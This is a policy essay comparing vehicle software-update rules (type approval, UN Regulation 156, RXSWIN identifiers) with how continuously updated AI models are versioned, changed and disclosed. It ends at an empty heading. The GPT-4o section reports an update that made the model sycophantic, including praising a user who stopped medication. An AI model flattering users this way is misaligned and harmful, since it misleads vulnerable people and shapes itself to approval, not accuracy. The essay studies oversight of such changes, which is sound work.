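# What vehicle software update rules can teach the governance of continuously updated AI models

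## How vehicles and AI models are approved, released and changed

Vehicle software update rules govern how a manufacturer may change a car's software once the car is on the market. They are relevant to AI governance because companies also keep changing large AI models after release. Both industries face the problem that the public may use a different version of the product from the one on which the safety evidence is based.

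Suppose a laboratory tests a car's automatic emergency braking in March, and in October the manufacturer sends new braking software to every car of that model. Or suppose a company publishes figures on how often its AI model refuses dangerous requests, and a few weeks later rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Both sets of results still describe the versions tested, but someone has to check whether they hold for the versions now in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, uses the term "chain of custody" for the link that would settle this, an externally verifiable connection between the model a company evaluated and the model its users get.

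Vehicle regulators have had longer to work on that link, and they have taken two approaches. In Europe, Japan and many other places, the government decides whether a vehicle can be sold before it goes on sale. In the United States, the manufacturer makes that decision, and the government holds it to account afterwards.

### Type approval

Type approval is the permission a government authority gives, before sale, to a vehicle design shown to meet the rules. It covers every variant and version of a "type", meaning a group of vehicles that share certain essential features, so one approval can cover a very large number of cars.

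Many of the technical requirements come from WP.29, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. WP.29 works under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's decisions. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains in *UNECE Type Approval* that every other country applying a UN regulation accepts the approvals the agency issues under it. According to a legislative proposal by the European Commission (2020), a new regulation can enter into force six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless a blocking minority objects. EU law then adopts the regulation, either as a requirement or as an alternative to the EU's own rules.

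*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the EU's approval procedure. The manufacturer gives the authority a folder of documents describing the design. A technical service, usually a testing laboratory designated by the authority, then tests vehicles representative of the type. Where a test allows a range of values, such as for speed or load, the laboratory may pick any value in the range, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test. The laboratory and the authority may also examine any software and algorithms they consider necessary. The authority must refuse approval if it finds that the design poses a serious risk to safety, even if the design meets every requirement. If the design passes, the authority issues a numbered certificate and keeps the whole file, including a chronological index of later changes, for ten years after the approval ends.

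From then on, the manufacturer certifies each car it builds as matching the approved type. The authority checks this on samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless another rule sets the interval.

When a software change alters any of the particulars in the file, the manufacturer must tell the authority without delay. The authority then decides whether amended paperwork is enough, whether the laboratory must test again, or whether the company has to apply for a new approval. *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (Zastrow, 2021), a set of slides by a certification expert at the carmaker Stellantis, describes a case in which a company has new steering software that affects compliance with the UN's steering regulation. The company gives the software a new identification number, obtains an extension of its existing approval, and notifies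 the authorities that the new version is cleared for cars already on the road. The software goes to owners only after these steps. At the periodic roadworthiness inspection, an official can check that the car has an authorised version.

A type-approval authority can act before a software change reaches the road if the change affects something in the file. A redesigned music player would ordinarily be released without going through this process. In 2021 the process was not yet fully in place, since Zastrow's list of open points included national registration laws that still had to be harmonised before such updates could reach registered cars everywhere.

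### Self-certification in the United States

The United States has no type approval for cars. Its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be practicable and "stated in objective terms". NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the agency does not certify vehicles. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle complies, and must by law use "reasonable care" in doing so.

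NHTSA's powers begin after that. It can find that a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect that no standard covers. After either finding, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. A company can face civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation, including failure to send the notices.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, has described type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the US system as "trust-but verify". It notes that NHTSA can test any new car from any dealer's lot, and argues that this threat pushes companies to build in a margin above the legal minimum. The Council is an interested party, but the incentive is plausible. It is weaker for software than for a bumper, because a test provides evidence only about the software version on the car that day.

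An American manufacturer needs nobody's permission to change a vehicle's software. It decides for itself whether the new version still meets the standards and whether an update that fixes a fault legally counts as a recall. Raviv, in an article for Bloomberg Law, advises companies to document the recall decision thoroughly. NHTSA learns of an update that looks harmless when something goes wrong or when the agency checks for itself.

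The two systems are less separate than this suggests. The international carmakers' federation, OICA, notes in *The 58 Agreement* (2015) that the 1958 treaty recognises self-certification as an alternative to type approval. Zastrow mentions a UN group working on technical requirements for software updates that countries without type approval could use.

### Over-the-air updates

An over-the-air update is new software sent to a vehicle wirelessly, usually over the mobile phone network. Tesla adopted the method early, as Hinderer notes in a short guide for car buyers, and other manufacturers followed. Before over-the-air updates, workshops could load new software by cable, but owners had to bring their cars in, so changes were few and slow.

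A car contains up to 150 electronic control units and about 100 million lines of code, with 300 million lines expected by 2030, according to Forensic Magazine's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles*, a reprint of a UN announcement from 2020.

Type approval used to rest on the largely unstated assumption that a car that leaves the factory in line with its certificate stays that way, apart from wear and repairs, so cars were checked at the factory. Once a manufacturer can rewrite the steering or braking software of every car it has sold, checking a factory sample is no longer enough to establish how those cars will behave a year later. Zastrow observes that manufacturers wanted to go beyond repairs and add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already registered. Such a function may not have existed when the laboratory tested the type.

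A second difficulty is that the parts of a car depend on one another. In the recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022), the European Commission reasons that an update to one system may affect how other approved systems work. A company could therefore disrupt a regulated system by changing something that no rule covers.

WP.29 responded with *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), which keeps the approval of the vehicle type and adds an audit of the company's procedures for handling updates. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency stresses in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this is far from conventional vehicle regulation, because its assessors examine a management system and interview the people who run it. Zastrow describes the aim as ensuring that the software on a vehicle "is and stays compliant" with its approval.

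WP.29 adopted the regulation in June 2020 together with one on cybersecurity. According to CLEPA's *New rules for securing cyberattacks in connected vehicles*, a notice from the European parts suppliers' association, 53 countries took part in the adoption, not including the United States. The EU phased in the update rules, starting in July 2022 with new vehicle types whose manufacturers update approved features after registration. The rules extended to all new types in July 2024 and have applied to every new complete vehicle since July 2026. From July 2029, they will also apply to vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a truck chassis that receives its body elsewhere.

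Software that learns fits the older assumption even less well. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, raises the possibility that automated vehicles could change their own code in use as they learn from their driving. The Forum concludes that such a change could invalidate the original certification, because the certificate would describe a different combination of vehicle and software. In the simpler, everyday case, engineers write a new version and the company sends it out.

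### How an AI model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To train one, a company runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes how the model answers. The company then tests what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack, and how it behaves, such as how often it refuses harmful requests.

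Most large providers publish results of this kind in a document called a system card or model card. Abraham and Bucknall count forty pages in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and more than two hundred in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports how refusal rates and safety results changed from Gemini 3 Pro.

Release usually takes two forms. Developers reach the model through an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests and receive answers. Everyone else mostly meets it in a chatbot. Other companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also host models on their own cloud services. In all these cases the model stays on a company's servers, and each request goes to whatever those servers are running at that moment. An update needs no download and no cooperation from the user. (Models whose weights the developer publishes are different,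 since anyone who downloads a copy can keep it as it is.)

The release of an AI model resembles American self-certification of vehicles more than type approval, because the provider gathers the evidence and publishes its own account of it. But AI providers have no equivalent of the federal safety standards, which set objective requirements that a car must meet.

### Snapshots, aliases and deployed systems

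A snapshot is a version of a model that does not change after release. OpenAI's API, for instance, offers one under the name gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. According to Google's cloud documentation, its automatically updated alias for a Gemini model "always points to the latest stable model". A developer who uses an alias gets improvements without changing any code, but their earlier tests may have been run on a model that the alias no longer refers to.

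Abraham and Bucknall traced deepseek-chat, a model name used by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases over nineteen months. A program that called deepseek-chat throughout that period would have used a series of different models.

Readers cannot tell from the form of a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used identifiers that carry no date but still refer to fixed snapshots. Many system cards are also hard to match to a snapshot because they name a product family. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main without specifying which dated snapshot produced them. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants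 without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it means that not every number in the card describes the released model.

Even with a fixed snapshot, much of the product could still change. Users deal with a deployed system, which consists of the weights plus the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), safety classifiers, tools, routing and numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall sort the possible changes into three layers.

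The model layer holds the weights. A provider changes them when it trains the model further or replaces it with a smaller one trained to imitate it. Abraham and Bucknall also place quantization here, which is storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time. Their example is gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The hosting company Together AI discloses that it serves the model in a compact format called MXFP4, while another host, Groq, does not disclose the precision it uses. Customers who request the model by name may get somewhat different behaviour from the two hosts.

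The system layer surrounds the model's weights. It includes the system prompt, the documents and tools the model can consult, the computing effort it may spend on an answer, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. It also includes classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers. A provider can make a model noticeably stricter by changing a classifier, without changing any weights. This is similar to changing a vehicle's configuration parameters, which UN Regulation 156 counts as a software update. Abraham and Bucknall argue that AI rules mostly apply to the model itself, although many of the changes after release happen in the system layer.

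The surface layer is the part of the system that users interact with. A chatbot and an API that carry the same model name may run different versions, with different instructions and filters, and a chatbot may switch models in the middle of a conversation. Filters can also depend on the host. Microsoft's Azure service, by default, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore has to check separately whether the results hold for a business that uses the API.

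### Five vehicle mechanisms and their nearest AI counterparts

Vehicle regulators use five mechanisms to keep approvals and evidence up to date as software changes. The table compares each with its closest existing equivalent for AI models. Several entries come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

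| Mechanism | In vehicle regulation | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | The RXSWIN, a number for the software that matters to an approval | Snapshot names and aliases |
| Re-approval triggers | The authority decides whether a change needs new tests or a new approval | "Substantial modification" of a high-risk system under the AI Act |
| Approval of changes in advance | An audited software update management system | Changes that the provider of a high-risk system planned in its original assessment |
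| In-use monitoring | In-service monitoring and reporting, as in the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving | Post-market monitoring under the AI Act, and providers' own monitoring |
| Recalls | A formal defect finding, with duties to notify, remedy and report | Rollback to an earlier version, or withdrawal of a model |

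## How deployed AI models change and what the public is told

The vehicle mechanisms are worth borrowing only if AI models change enough after release to cast doubt on earlier test results. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the developers, who list updates in changelogs and sometimes explain publicly what went wrong with one. A few outsiders have also measured the changes, but their results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

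### What developers record in changelogs

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, analysed 143 changelog entries from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk here depends on a model's reach as well as its abilities, because a fault in a model can spread to every product built on it.

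The updates were a mixed lot. Anthropic let Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce longer outputs, Mistral added web search to its chatbot Le Chat, and DeepMind launched its Gemini app on iPhones. The Future Society judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% were mainly about safety and security. (Neither percentage matches a whole number of entries out of 143, so the denominator may have been slightly different.)

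The Future Society classified updates by what they could lead to and did not measure how much each one changed the risk. An iPhone app, for instance, puts a model in front of more people without making it more capable. The 61.1% figure shows that most listed updates could plausibly have increased risk, which is a good reason to look at them, but it does not show that they did.

Another problem with relying on changelogs is that developers write them. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers they scored keep a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. So the 4.8% could mean that few updates improved safety, or that developers improved safety more often and did not record it. An update that accidentally makes a model behave worse will also look harmless in a changelog, because the developer doesn't know about the problem when it writes the entry.

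The same study has firmer evidence that the models themselves changed. The Future Society compared updated models with their initial releases on standard benchmarks and found that accuracy rose by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. If updates improve a model's reasoning, the company's pre-launch tests for dangerous capabilities may understate what the model can now do.

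### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, had already compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. They found substantial differences, with some scores rising and others falling, according to *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the nonprofit research group TAIRC.

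Part of the apparent decline came from formatting. Code from the later versions seemed less likely to run, but it did better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about the limits of AI, objected that public discussion of the study had confused capability with behaviour. A model can give a worse answer to a particular prompt and still be just as able to solve the problem.

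The objection is right about capability, but a change in behaviour can still cause trouble. If a company's program automatically runs code that the model writes, extra formatting can break the program even when the code itself is good. TAIRC makes a related point about research. An update might improve a model on most tasks but change how it refuses one narrow category of requests, and a university studying those refusals would be studying something different.

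An outside test cannot identify why a model's answers changed. Suppose a public agency tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets different answers. The provider may have updated the model, revised its safety policy or changed which tools the model can use. The difference could also come from randomness in how models generate text, or from a flaw in the agency's test. Without a record of changes, the agency has no good way to choose between these explanations.

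### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failed update in unusual detail. It launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had released five major updates focused on the model's personality and helpfulness, without changing its name. In late April 2025, an update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

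OpenAI updates a model by first training it on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model respond to prompts, scores the responses, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Changing the mix of signals changes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment.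 It did not publish results from training the model without each change in turn, so the explanation, though plausible, is unproven.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. The automated evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The test users seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly dealt with harm by malicious users, rather than the harm a model can do by encouraging a vulnerable person's worst ideas.

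Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against positive measurements. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account suggests that the A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, and the test measured whether users approved, so a model that flatters people could do well in both. The testers' vague unease was the only part of the review that did not depend on a metric, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the metrics.

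The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

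Much of the evidence came from the public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. CNN reported one exchange, which The Future Society repeats, in which a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you". By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

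OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had also said too little. On 29 April, it explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but did not mention the testers' doubts or its decision to launch despite them. The public learned the most important facts about the review only because OpenAI chose to publish a second account. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI models closely, had criticised the first post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which he compared to a good postmortem after a service outage.

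After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to list known limitations. The April update had passed the tests OpenAI had at the time, which shows that repeating a model's original tests after each update would not be enough.

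### Faults that changed Claude's behaviour in 2025

OpenAI knew it had changed GPT-4o, but Anthropic had not meant to change the behaviour of its Claude models when users reported worse answers in August and early September 2025. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a news report on the company's technical postmortem.

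One fault was a routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It corrupted some of the text generated by Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and by Sonnet 4 for just over a week. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It interfered with the step that picks out the most likely next pieces of text, and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

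Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them. But two people could send the same request to the same named model on the same day and get answers of different quality, depending on which machines handled each request. InfoQ quotes Anthropic as saying that the faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints confusing and hard to trace to a cause.

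*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's collection of incident notices, shows when users got an explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, with the effect growing from 29 August, and that a separate bug had affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August. It had fixed both by 5 September. On 12 September it added that one of the bugs had also affected Opus 3, and on 17 September it published the postmortem. Someone who used Sonnet 4 on 6 August therefore waited almost five weeks to learn that the answer might have been faulty, and could not tell from the notice whether their request was affected.

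A rule requiring companies to announce changes would not have helped much here, because Anthropic could not announce what it had not noticed. A fixed snapshot would not have protected users either, because the faults were outside the weights. The engineer Mike Hearn, commenting on the postmortem, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of software. Anthropic's plans included more sensitive evaluations and running quality checks in more places.

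### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026, this time caused mostly by deliberate changes. Users complained that Claude had become worse at programming in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Anthropic had not changed the models' weights, and developers using the models through the API were unaffected.

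On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort would be much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, but users still complained. The company then added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find. Most people stayed on medium, so telling users about a change evidently does not mean that they will act on it. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

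On 26 March, Anthropic engineers made a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do this on every later turn. The model kept working, but without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

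The change on 16 April shows that a system prompt can affect a model's quality. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and, unless a task needed more, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found that on one test both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Because the engineers compared the same models with and without particular lines, this is better evidence of causation than OpenAI had for its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

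The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so to outsiders they would have looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal feedback. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make the model less capable.

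How quickly a company found a fault seems to have depended partly on how obvious it was. OpenAI took a few days to spot a chatbot that praised almost anything, whereas the routing error in 2025 lasted a month. But in all these cases, users complained loudly enough for a company to investigate and publish what it found. They cannot show how many changes went unnoticed, or how many a company fixed without telling anyone.

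### Update opacity

Even a harmless update can cause problems for people used to the old version. A doctor who works with a diagnostic system for months learns when to trust it and which of its warnings tend to be false alarms. After an update, some of those lessons may be wrong, and the doctor has no particular reason to suspect this.

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users cannot explain why a system now gives a different output for the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) develop the idea in *Update Opacity*. They argue that users need enough information about a change to adjust how they rely on the system, but don't need to understand every technical detail. That information may not exist, may be in a document the user has no time to find, or may be too technical to use.

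Their main example is an imagined AI system that helps hospital staff decide where to treat stroke patients. Eight months after the system enters use, a software update to the hospitals' CT scanners slightly changes the images. The provider retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves a little, and the system still meets all its requirements. But it now recommends transferring some elderly patients to a specialist centre more often, and borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often.

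Suppose that, four days later, a doctor who has not heard about the update follows the system's advice to keep monitoring a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre. The patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system's behaviour had changed. The update is an improvement on average, but the patient is harmed because the system no longer behaves as the doctor had learned to expect.

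Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every change would fail because most updates make no difference to how a given user should act. A doctor who receives a stream of notices about retraining and software libraries will probably stop reading them and miss the one about elderly patients. Stopping updates altogether would also be a mistake, since the stroke system would get worse as the scanners changed.

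This is a good argument against interrupting every user about every change, but a much weaker one against recording every change somewhere. Auditors and researchers can search a long log, and users who don't need it can ignore it. Ferrario and Hatherley want both a short notice on the doctor's screen that names the affected patients and a fuller record for the people who oversee the system. A public record carries risks, though, because detailed disclosures can reveal security weaknesses or help people misuse a model, as TAIRC points out.

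To decide which changes deserve a notice, Ferrario and Hatherley propose a numerical rule. The provider chooses a set of measurements that matter for the system's purpose, such as accuracy, robustness and performance for particular groups of patients. Call the results at time $t$ the list $m(t)$. Some results are bad enough to require reassessment or withdrawal. For updates that stay within the acceptable range, the provider calculates how far the current results have moved from those at deployment, and tells users if the distance exceeds a threshold:

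$$\Delta(m(t_0), m(t_i)) > \epsilon$$

Here $t_0$ is the time of deployment, $t_i$ is the time of the latest update, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. The distance $\Delta$ can be as simple as the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. Suppose that accuracy starts at 0.95, the lowest acceptable value is 0.90, and the threshold is 0.03. Three updates in a row each reduce accuracy by 0.015, which is too little to trigger a notice by itself. The third brings the total change to 0.045, so users get a notice while accuracy is still acceptable, at 0.905. Comparing each version only with the previous one would have missed this. A provider would probably need to reset the starting point after each notice, or users who had already adjusted would keep receiving warnings about the same change.

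The rule depends heavily on what the provider measures. In the stroke example, overall accuracy improves, so the provider would catch the change for elderly patients only if it measured their results separately. Measuring groups separately is feasible for a system with one purpose and a known group of users. It is much harder for a general chatbot, which people use for programming, medical questions and personal advice, because the provider may not know what each of them relies on. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a rule based on its existing measurements might well have classed the GPT-4o update as too small to mention.

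## Version identifiers

Someone who got a garbled answer from Claude in August 2025 could not tell from the model's name and the date which server configuration had produced it. Vehicle regulators, by contrast, want an inspector to be able to plug a reader into a car, get a number, and find the approval that covers the car's software. That number is the RXSWIN, or "Regulation X Software Identification Number".

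### How an RXSWIN works

The X in RXSWIN stands for the number of a UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the identifier for steering software is R79SWIN. Under the UN text of Regulation 156, the manufacturer chooses each identifier, which represents all the software that contributes to the characteristics approved under the regulation it is numbered for. A car can therefore have many RXSWINs. *Software identification using RxSWIN for homologation*, a page from msg, an IT consultancy that works with carmakers, estimates that 30 to 50 UN regulations matter for a typical vehicle project, though rules on parts such as door locks may involve no software.

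The identifiers do not correspond one-to-one with the car's control units. Steering may depend on several control units, and one control unit may run software that affects both steering and braking. An update to that unit could require a new identifier for steering, for braking, for both or for neither.

When a manufacturer modifies relevant software, it must change the RXSWIN if the modification leads to an extension of the existing approval or to a new one. Otherwise the RXSWIN stays the same, even though the code is different. For example, if a company fixes an error in how the steering computer stores diagnostic messages and the approval doesn't change, the software might go from version 4.1 to 4.2 while the R79SWIN stays the same.

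An authority needs the manufacturer's register to find out exactly which code belongs to an RXSWIN. Regulation 156 requires an auditable register for each RXSWIN, listing the relevant software versions before and after an update, together with data for checking the files, such as hashes. A hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. The manufacturer also needs a procedure for checking that the versions on a component match those listed under the RXSWIN.

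In Zastrow's steering example, the original software has the identifier R79SWIN 0023, which belongs to approval 00322, extension 00. The new software has the identifier R79SWIN 0024, under extension 01 of the same approval. An inspector can read the identifier from a car and trace it to the matching extension. A car without the update would still show 0023. If a car shows 0025 and no extension covers that number, it has software that the authority has not approved. According to msg, such a car has to stay off the road.

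The inspector reads the number through the OBD port, the socket that garages use for diagnostics. Manufacturers that do not store RXSWINs in the car must instead tell the authority which software versions belong to which approvals, update that declaration whenever a version changes, and make the versions readable through the same socket. Either way, the manufacturer must protect the stored information against tampering and explain its method to the authority in confidence.

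During the inspection, the inspector compares a version number chosen by the manufacturer with a list of approved numbers, but does not examine the steering code itself. This would catch an unapproved version that has its own number, but it would miss altered software that still carries an approved one. Detecting the altered software would require hashing the files in the car and comparing the results with the hashes in the register.

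### The 01 series of amendments

The original regulation made the RXSWIN optional, with requirements that apply "where a vehicle type uses RXSWIN". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April 2024 proposal that would have made the identifier mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without it by 2028. WP.29 adopted a revised text, the "01 series of amendments", in November 2025. The entry records 42 votes in favour and none against, with 43 treaty members present.

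The UN working group on software updates now describes RXSWINs as "mandated by the 01 series", according to the draft mandate in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). However, a paper on how to interpret the amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, exempts approvals for systems whose software the manufacturer does not plan to update. The exemption saves paperwork, but a system without an identifier could still need an urgent fix for an unexpected fault.

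Making the identifier mandatory required changes beyond Regulation 156, because steering, braking and other systems have their own regulations and approval forms. During 2026, the working group has been drafting amendments to more than a dozen of these regulations, including those on emergency braking, speed limiters and automated lane keeping. Manufacturers would have to give the testing laboratory enough information to identify the hardware and software configuration uniquely. The approval forms would record the RXSWIN and how to read it. A manufacturer could also obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered, and could keep extending an approval for updates after it stops building the model.

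At a February meeting, the carmakers' federation OICA doubted that adding RXSWIN provisions to every regulation would achieve much and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). By September the working group had agreed on four of six open items, one of them only in principle. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) show that the wording on cybersecurity and automated lane keeping needed more work, and that the Netherlands was concerned about discontinued vehicles and multiple approvals. The committee above the working group did not adopt the package that month and asked for the amended text as an official document for its next session.

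Japan has asked whether approval authorities other than the one that granted an approval can see the manufacturer's register. If they cannot, an official abroad could match a car's software identification number (RXSWIN) to an approval but could not check which files the number covers. Japan also asked whether a manufacturer can carry out approval-relevant updates under a regulation that does not yet mention software identification. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Japanese draft from September that would have dropped the duty to declare software versions to the authority for cars that do not store their RXSWINs. Japan's November draft keeps that duty and adds a link for tracing each version to its RXSWIN.

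### What outsiders can learn from AI model names

AI providers use identifiers too, and Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how much an outsider can do with them. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and whether safety results refer to a particular version, and four further questions apply only to hosts.

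One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence in more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not rescore the companies. Two independent raters would have been better for the questions that need judgement. Whenever every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples, which makes those zeros more reliable.

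The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study. The individual answers are more useful than these totals, which mix very different things and can include points for a well-written retirement policy.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
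| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The changelogs mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four of the nine companies describe changes in how an existing version behaves. (Abraham and Bucknall write "four" in the sentence and give 3/9 as the score beside it.)

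To test the chain of custody, they checked whether each company's most recent safety document named a unique version, whether that version was still available through the API, and whether the document explained the methods well enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain at any of the nine companies. Anthropic came closest, since it names a fixed snapshot for Claude Opus 4.7. But the company's own server supplies the model name in an API response, and an outsider cannot check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name are the ones Anthropic tested.

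An RXSWIN would also fail this strict standard if the inspector had only the number, and someone willing to take Anthropic's word could connect the API name to the system card. Most of the other companies have a simpler problem, which is that the safety document does not identify the snapshot it describes. Adding the snapshot's name would take them almost no effort.

Chatbot versions are harder to identify, because none of the seven companies that run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it uses. A regulator testing one therefore has no equivalent of the OBD port. The same model name can also mean different things on different hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

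Replicate, another host, has gone furthest towards a proper identifier. It labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this lets an evaluator verify later that the host is serving exactly the same files. This slightly overstates what the hash proves, because the evaluator still has to trust that the server answering the request is running the files with that hash. But Replicate's system shows that hashed identifiers are practical in a commercial service.

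### An RXSWIN for an AI model

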